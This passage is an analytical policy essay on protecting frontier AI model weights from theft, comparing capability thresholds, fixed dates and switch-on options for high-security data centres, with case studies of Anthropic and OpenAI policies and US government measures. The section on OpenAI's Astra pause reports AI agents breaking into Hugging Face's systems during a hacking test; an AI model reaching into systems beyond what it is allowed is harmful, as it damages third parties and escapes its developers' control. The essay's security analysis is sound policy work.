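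### How early the threshold has to come

A threshold prevents exposure only if a model reaches it a full lead time before a dangerous model exists. The developer can work out where to put it by multiplying the rate of progress by the lead time:

Trigger score = danger score − (points gained per year × lead time in years)

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results, has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. If 167 is the first dangerous score, developers would need to start a two-year security upgrade when the best score is 28 to 30 points lower, at 137 to 139. That is just above the scores of o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Developers who waited for a score of 167 would have started in September 2026 and finished two years too late.

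The table repeats the calculation for other lead times, assuming the same rate of progress throughout.

| Lead time | Distance below the danger | Trigger for a danger at 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 4 points | About 163 |
| 1 year | 14 to 15 points | 152 to 153 |
| 2 years | 28 to 30 points | 137 to 139 |
| 3 years | 42 to 45 points | 122 to 125 |

One threshold therefore cannot work for a whole security programme. A developer could safely wait until its models scored 163 to introduce a new approval rule, but by then it would be almost three years late in setting requirements for a chip maker.

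The calculation also depends on the rate of progress and the score at which the danger arrives, and nobody knew either in 2024. A developer that expected progress of only 10 points a year would have set its two-year trigger at 147. At the actual rate of about 15 points, it would have had 16 months' warning instead of 24. A developer that predicted the rate correctly but expected the danger at 182 would have set the trigger at 152 and had only 12 months. A general index may also miss a sudden jump in one skill, such as the improvement in hacking that AISI measured in April 2026.

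To give developers years of warning, a threshold based on task length has to be set surprisingly low. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a hacking threshold that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, security challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years. A threshold that gave two years' warning of that capability would therefore have to be set at tasks of seven and a half minutes, and one that gave three years' warning at tasks of less than one minute. Few boards would approve a shielded building because a model could do tasks that short.

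Anthropic's original policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives ninefold growth a year as an example of the normal pace. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and two years of warning would need an 81-fold buffer. If progress doubled in speed, the sixfold buffer would last only five months.

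Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. It said that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It thought the risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly, but accepted that it might later need numerical predictions.

A developer that gets too little warning can still avoid exposure by stopping work until its security catches up. The pause lasts for the lead time minus the warning, so a developer with a lead time of 24 months and ten months of warning would have to stop for 14 months. The leading American developers are only about two months apart, so few would keep a promise to pause that long unless their competitors stopped too. A promise to pause is much more believable when the missing security measures take only weeks to put in place.

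### What the developers' policies require

The three leading developers differ in how firmly they tie security to capability thresholds. The table shows the clauses most relevant to theft. Google DeepMind's entries describe its 2025 framework, and OpenAI's combine the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework with what the company did in August 2026.

| Developer | Threshold | Security for the weights | Does work stop if security is late? |
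|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing ASL-3 protections; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Only under conditions about competitors |
| Anthropic | AI that fully automates AI research or doubles the pace of AI progress | Research into much stronger security; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Only under conditions about competitors |
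| OpenAI | "Critical" hacking ability | Stricter controls, with no RAND level | Yes, for work that falls short of them |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help towards mass casualties | SL2 recommended | May depend on what other developers do |
| Google DeepMind | AI that could automate AI research | SL4 recommended | May depend on what other developers do |

None of these clauses calls for SL5. SL4 appears only as a recommendation, even for AI that could take over AI research, the ability that makes theft so damaging in *AI 2027*.

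Anthropic once made the strongest promise of the three. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

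Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with company plans and non-binding recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also stopped defining lists of controls for future models because it had found them too rigid. Under the new version, developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe from particular kinds of attacker. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of dated goals, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

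Anthropic now commits to delaying work in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. The first situation would be rare because leading developers are so close in capability. The second requires good information about rivals' security, which they have reason to keep secret. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

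Critics regard this as a retreat. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin is right about what the policy requires, but Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it later did. The old commitments would also have been hard to keep when the necessary protections take years to build.

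OpenAI's framework has a firmer rule for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level, but let the company decide what those controls should be.

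The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets developers choose their security level. Signatories must name the attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and they may add protections in stages as their models improve. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

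METR based its example framework mainly on this code. The code's listed protections include encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them and guarding against insiders. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt. METR's framework requires SL3 at its thresholds, but METR notes that the code does not prescribe these thresholds or the measures attached to them. Under the code, a developer that expects attacks from states should plan for them, but it does not have to reach SL4 or SL5 by any date.

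### Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade

In May 2025, Anthropic became subject to its own threshold rule and had the required standard, ASL-3, ready. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are groups of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic had published its planned security controls for this level in October 2024. Anyone accessing model weights would need a physical login device and approval from more than one person. Staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weights files would help expose intruders. Many of these measures were already in place.

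Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's latest model at the time, did not need the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic started implementing the standard anyway because it expected that a model released soon might need it. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, about seven months after publishing its plans. It had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold for helping people make weapons.

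Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers the standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a state or under its pressure. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

Anthropic justified the change by saying it was mainly worried that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the model did not change the risk much. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private but weaker if the thief publishes the weights,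 because anyone could then download a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo the leak the way it might fix a jailbreak.

The change also means that Anthropic could meet ASL-3 without stopping a spy on its own staff. RAND's experts thought using such a spy was one of the methods most likely to work for a state.

Anthropic has not shown whether it could have met the wider standard on time. The change may reflect a sincere reassessment, an approaching deadline or both. The case also does not show that thresholds give enough warning for state-level hardening, because most of the published controls were software, staff procedures and ordinary equipment, which a company can introduce in months.

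### OpenAI's Astra pause

OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical, its two highest levels of hacking capability, faster than anyone could have built a secure data centre. The company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, about seven months after the release of the first High model.

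OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and more monitoring. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to the new environments. Safety and alignment work had priority. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

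The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The incident might have led to much of this work even if Astra had scored lower.

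Still, OpenAI did stop work that fell short, despite the real setback, and this is good evidence that a threshold can lead to quick action. It is much weaker evidence about protection against states. OpenAI was still defining its stronger requirements in the weeks when it needed them. Most of the new controls were meant to keep models from reaching other systems, and the company did not name a RAND level for protecting the weights. Astra's weights also existed throughout the weeks when OpenAI was moving work to safer environments, so pausing research could not remove the risk of theft.

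If OpenAI had started a two-year security project in response to its first High model, the project would finish in February 2028, about 17 months after the company designated Astra as Critical. Even a twelve-month emergency programme, as in Dean's forecast, would finish five months after the designation. The High threshold left enough time for new software and monitoring but much too little for chips and buildings.

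### A threshold that Anthropic met on a forecast

A developer can get more warning by basing its threshold on what it expects future models to do. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace and AI's own contribution could plausibly be the main cause.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told potential investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. On 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document saying it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a new filing the next day, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the document concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of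 the company's research.

Under the forecast, Anthropic had some time before its models reached that level, but it is not clear how much. The two filings were only eight days apart. If Anthropic waited for the SL4 recommendation before it began building, the work would finish in time only if the models it expected were years away. An expected doubling in the pace of progress makes that unlikely.

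Anthropic has also found this threshold hard to define. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That makes sense for detecting the start of runaway improvement, but it is less useful for deciding when to guard the weights, since a model that greatly speeds up research is worth stealing even if other obstacles keep the overall pace steady.

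Anthropic did delay its next model to improve security, but apparently not because of the threshold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, more than two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

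A six-week delay could use up more than two-thirds of a two-month lead. It is also long enough for useful work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But six weeks is only about 6 per cent of a two-year construction project.

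### When dates fail

A fixed date avoids arguments about whether a model has reached a threshold, but the developer has to choose the date using a forecast. If AI progresses more slowly than expected, the developer would pay interest on a facility it did not yet need while the equipment aged. If it also had to apply the strictest rules from that date, its researchers would lose time for little benefit.

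A fixed date can just as easily be too late. A developer that relied on Lifland's earlier forecast and planned to reach SL5 at the end of 2029 would be two and a half years late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in mid-2027. The developer could move the date forward, but the builders might not be able to finish the work sooner.

Developers also miss dates or change them. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had ended. The delay was harmless and gave staff time to improve the tests, but the company then extended the interval to six months. A developer could offer equally sensible reasons for extending an SL5 deadline, though that would be much more serious.

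Anthropic's roadmap shows the appeal and the limits of voluntary dates. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic controlled most of the work on this software project. It treats its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them just because it has missed them.

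Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has kept to a date. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The blog accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Construction dates are easier to check if the developer publishes them in advance and lets an inspector visit the site. It is easier for an inspector to confirm that a shielded room exists than to confirm that a model has doubled the pace of research.

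### Combining thresholds and dates

A developer could use an early threshold to start building protections and a later one to require that they be finished. In March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research: the ability to automate a junior researcher's work and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Its current policy has only one, but Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

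Suppose that construction takes two years, that switching on the protection takes another six months, and that the danger again begins at 167 on Epoch AI's index. The developer should start building when its best model scores about 130 to 132, and start switching on the protection at about 160. Researchers would then be free of the strictest rules for most of the time between those two scores. The early threshold would sometimes lead a developer to build too soon, so it should first trigger inexpensive work with long lead times, such as sending requirements to chip makers.

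A fixed date can serve as a backstop in case the tests miss something. The developer would start construction when a model reached the early threshold or on the fixed date, whichever came first. Faster progress than expected would then bring the work forward, and a flawed test could not delay it indefinitely. However, the developer would sometimes have to start while its models were still far from dangerous. To make this less likely, it could allow a postponement if outside reviewers agreed that the danger was more than a full lead time away.

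Forecasts can also set the starting date directly. Under the framework that METR based on the EU code, developers estimate when they will reach higher levels of risk. A developer could subtract its lead time from that estimate and recalculate whenever either changed. The hard part is choosing which date in the forecast to use. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder has a median date of January 2030 and gives a 10 per cent chance of one by June 2027. A three-year project would have to start in January 2027 to be ready by the median date, but should have started in June 2024 to be ready by the earlier one.

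Any combined rule must also cover what happens when a dangerous model is about to arrive and the protection is unfinished. A developer gains most by stopping before training, because there are then no weights to steal. For several dangers, METR's example requires SL3 before a developer creates a model that reaches the threshold. Anthropic's delay of pretraining had the same advantage, whereas OpenAI discovered Astra's abilities only after the model existed. But a rule that applies before training depends on predicting what the finished model will be able to do, which developers have found difficult.

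Amodei would like the law to support pauses of this kind. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei would rather block training and deployment until suitable safeguards exist than limit the computing power available for AI research, because a block would give companies a reason to build the safeguards sooner. He suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause was warranted. If the centre judged every American developer by the same standard, a developer that had finished its security work early could keep training while slower competitors waited.

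## Can protection be prepared now and switched on later, and who would pay?

A developer could build secure facilities early but wait to impose the strictest rules on its researchers until a model needs them. Supporters of optionality want this because it would remove most of the delay between choosing SL5 and having it. But the developer would have to pay for much of the protection without knowing whether it would be needed, and would still have to switch the protection on in time.

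### Two kinds of option

In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo asks the US government to create this option for the whole country. Federal agencies would fund research on tamper-resistant chips and safer software. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would set up small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not pretrain new ones. If the pilots succeeded, one of the two departments would lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and public-private partnerships would run them, as with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

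The SL5 Task Force wants each developer to have its own option to activate SL5. Thiergart and colleagues set a target that, by 2028 or 2029, a developer should be able to do this within six months of deciding to.

The option to switch to SL5 within six months is expensive, because the developer must already have everything that takes longer than that to obtain, including the building and the chips, when it decides to switch. The option mainly lets the developer postpone the restrictions on research. If SL5 slowed research by 20 per cent (an invented figure), a developer that worked under it for three years would lose about seven months of progress, while one that switched it on for only the last six months would lose little more than one month.

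The early stages of Nevo's plan cost less but provide less. After a successful pilot, the country would know how to build a secure data centre and have room for a few finished models. A developer would still have to wait for a full-scale site to train a model at SL5. Nevo argues that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is reasonable for research and construction, but using the option would slow progress, so the difficult decision about whether to use it comes later.

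### What has to be ready

The table lists what a developer would need on the day it decided to switch, and what each item would cost until then.

| Preparation | Needed on the day of the decision | Cost while unused |
|---|---|---|
| Building and chips | A shielded site with power, and suitable chips that engineers have installed and tested | Loss of value, interest and guards, but less if the site does ordinary work |
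| Staff | Enough people with the highest internal clearance to cover every shift | Repeated vetting, and pay if they have no other work |
| Research software | Approved versions of every tool that reads the weights | Constant retesting as the tools change |
| Suppliers | Signed contracts and a stock of trusted spare parts | Storage, and parts that go out of date |
| Authority | A named person or body that can order the switch | Almost no money, but time to reach agreement |

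Chips are likely to be the most expensive item to leave idle. If a $10 billion cluster lasted five years, leaving it unused for two would waste $4 billion. The developer could put up the building first and buy the chips later, but then delivery, installation and testing would have to fit into the six months. Nevo suggests that the government might keep reserves of critical AI components, similar to the American oil reserve. However, AI chips become outdated within a few years, while stored oil remains useful for decades.

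Land and permits are cheaper to hold, and a developer that waits may not get them. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that some American states and localities are imposing moratoriums on new data centres.

Software costs less than chips, but it is harder to keep ready. Under the task force's standard, the enclaves that hold the weights run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, which proves that nobody has changed the approved version. This includes the tools for training a model, running it and studying its internals. Nevo says leading developers can have up to billions of lines of code, and researchers change their tools constantly. A realistic plan would keep a small set of essential tools approved and accept that experiments that need other tools would stop on the day of the switch.

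Developers also do not yet have a full list of what the six months must include, because Thiergart and colleagues have left most of the ordinary high-security controls to later revisions of the standard.

### What would happen during the six months

Moving the weights should be the quickest step. At one gigabyte per second, copying a 10-terabyte model onto encrypted disks takes less than three hours. Finding and deleting every other copy will take longer, since backups, test machines and each site that serves customers may have one.

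The choice is harder for a developer that sells the model. The task force's isolated network is not meant for serving the public, and neither is RAND's separate design for running models, which uses one-way data links (data diodes). The developer would therefore probably have to switch before releasing a model or withdraw it from sale.

Cutting connections would disrupt more people than moving the files. Research tools routinely download software, check logins and fetch data over outside networks. The developer must provide a copy of each service inside the isolated network or do without it. Engineers will probably discover some of these connections only when cutting them makes something stop working.

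The developer would also have to take away most employees' direct access to the weights. Dean assumed that 1,000 people at a leading developer used the weights in their daily research. If only 100 could do so after the switch, the other 900 would need restricted tools or different work. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers would have to climb at least two security levels. A developer that had already reached SL4 would have far less to change in six months.

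Testing has to come near the end, when there is little time left for repairs. Engineers could correct a faulty software rule in days, but if testers found a gap in the shielding or a flaw in the chips, the developer would miss the six-month target.

The model would remain exposed until the work was finished, and a state that learned of the decision would know roughly how long it had left to steal the weights. The developer could reduce this danger by limiting outgoing data and shortening access lists on the first day, since neither measure depends on the secure site.

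### Drills and partial activation

A developer that has never practised switching on its protections will probably find serious problems at the worst time. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every three months in "live-fire" exercises. The agencies would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and an insider's login details, and the systems' owners would have to fix critical flaws quickly. Commercial testers cannot imitate some of these methods.

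Such exercises would test only the defences already in use, so a developer would also need to rehearse the move to SL5. For example, it could bring an older model into the secure site and have its researchers work there for two weeks. If they worked at half their usual speed, the company would lose one week of research. With a drill every quarter, it would lose four weeks a year, about half the largest gap between the leading American developers in early 2026. An annual drill, or one with a tenth of the researchers, would be much easier to accept.

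Activating only part of the protection would also give the developer practice. The developer could protect only its most dangerous finished model and let a small group use it. RAND's facilities and Nevo's pilots could serve this purpose. Comer and Young's design allows for delays and intermittent availability, so it would suit occasional government work better than daily research.

However, none of these small sites is meant for training, so the developer would be training the protected model's successor somewhere less secure. If the successor was worth stealing as soon as it was finished, partial activation would always leave the newest model exposed. Partial activation is still useful when a single model has an unusually dangerous ability, but it cannot protect a lead in AI research for long.

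### Who gives the order

A company that owned a secure facility might keep postponing its use. It would already have paid for the building, and the main remaining drawback would be slower research, which a company in a close race would most want to avoid. Each month of delay would put off that slowdown, while the theft the facility was meant to prevent might never happen. The company could write down in advance what would trigger the switch, but it could also change that rule, as developers have changed their capability thresholds.

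An outside body could give the order instead. RAND describes four ways to get AI developers to meet security standards. A government that enforced standards for developers of high-risk models could order one to switch on its protections. If the government instead ran a programme authorising developers for federal use, it could withhold approval from a company that refused. An industry consortium that certified its members could withdraw the certificate of any that refused. The fourth way, self-regulation with more government help, would leave the decision with the company.

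Federal approval would most influence companies that depend on government contracts. A company that expected far more revenue from being first might accept losing its approval or certificate. Only a government with enforcement powers could reliably make such a company switch on the protection, though a government that wanted to stay ahead of China might also delay it.

The outside body would also have to learn about the model in time. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for government agencies to see certain advanced models before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly policy report, developers may give this access for up to 30 days before a broader release. An official who first saw a model during that period could not complete a six-month switch before its release, and the company might already have been using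 it internally for months. The outside body would need information about models during training, or reliable forecasts from the developer.

### An intruder who is already inside

Switching to SL5 cannot help if a state has already copied the weights. It can also fail if the state has an agent on the staff, because an agent with a clean record might pass the vetting and be among the few who keep access. Requiring two people for every sensitive action would make theft harder, but the developer would still be trusting someone it should have removed.

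The intruder may also be hidden in the machines' firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. In its draft on data centre security, NIST counts attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. Malicious code in the firmware or this controller can survive a new operating system, a replacement disk and even a factory reset.

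A developer therefore cannot make a compromised data centre safe just by disconnecting it and reinstalling the software. Disconnection would make it harder for hidden code to send weights out, but the code could still damage the model or wait for someone to carry data outside. NIST recommends a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks the firmware before a machine starts. This helps only if the attacker has not altered the component too, for instance during manufacture.

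This risk complicates the cheapest way of keeping a secure site ready, which is to use it for ordinary work. That recovers much of the site's cost, but every month of use gives an intruder more opportunities to get in. The developer could instead use most of the site and keep the machines meant for the weights sealed and disconnected. It would then pay for some idle chips, but far fewer than if the whole site sat empty.

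### Tens of billions in proportion

The cost looks manageable compared with what large technology companies already plan to spend. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. A $20 billion programme would equal about 3 per cent of that, a $50 billion programme about 7 per cent, and a $90 billion programme about 12 per cent.

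This comparison shows that the industry could raise the money, but not who would have to pay. The four companies do not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be among the first to need the protection. The $725 billion is also mostly for assets the companies expect to earn money from, whereas a sealed site earns nothing until someone uses it.

Nevo's figure is too broad for a budget because he does not separate spending on chips, which a developer might have bought anyway, from spending on shielding, guards and other security. If most of it is for chips that can do ordinary work, the extra cost could be much lower. But the figure covers building the sites, so it leaves out the cost of slower research.

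A $20 billion programme would cost the government more than four times the $4.6 billion that Nevo gives as the value of AI-related federal contracts in August 2023. His reasons why companies underinvest in security justify some public money, but they do not mean taxpayers must buy data centres for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The government and developers could reasonably split the costs. The government would pay for research, pilots and test attacks, whose results every developer could use. Developers would then rent space in the full-scale sites or build their own to the same standard. The government might also pay to keep some capacity empty for emergencies, since no single company has much reason to do so. This split would cost taxpayers less than Nevo's plan, but construction would depend more on companies' willingness to commit early.

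### What the US government has done

None of the American measures described here requires a developer to reach SL4 or SL5, as far as their published terms show. The most detailed is SP 800-239, the data centre draft that NIST wrote with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and opened for comment until 25 September. It is voluntary and does not use RAND's levels.

The draft covers the computers, networks and storage inside an AI data centre. It recommends close monitoring, repeated identity checks and human approval for critical actions, and mentions that some high-security sites can limit how fast data leaves. It does not cover the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain or staff, which NIST plans to address separately. Those include the parts of SL5 that take longest to put in place, so the draft does little to help a developer decide what to start building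 now.

NIST describes the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so even the final version may not set firm requirements. But voluntary NIST documents can become binding. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that some government contractors already have to follow SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 standard draws on.

NIST also held an online workshop on 22 and 23 July as part of its work on standards for secure AI data centres. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 standard, one by Jair Aguirre of RAND called "RAND SL3 Standard", and one on a federal framework for AI data centre security. Luis Cosio of the task force spoke about adapting the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. Being on the agenda does not make any of these official policy. An SL3 standard would not require protection against states,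 but it could make that protection easier to switch on later by bringing developers to a common starting point.

Congress has gone further for AI that the military buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the 2026 defence policy law tells the Pentagon to create a security framework for this technology, including its model weights and source code, and then write it into contracting rules. Those rules would bind the companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon. For highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to want, the requirements must be in line with the protections for national security systems. That could mean very strong security, but the law does not specify one of RAND's levels. A developer's models for other customers would be covered only if the Pentagon's rules became general practice.

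The White House has relied more on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, and the security partnerships in the June memorandum are voluntary. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

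The administration also has a framework for advanced models, which it had not published by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers or who may see it. If it sets a security level, outsiders cannot check which one. Chip makers and builders cannot plan for requirements they have not seen, though secrecy may keep details from attackers.

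In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.
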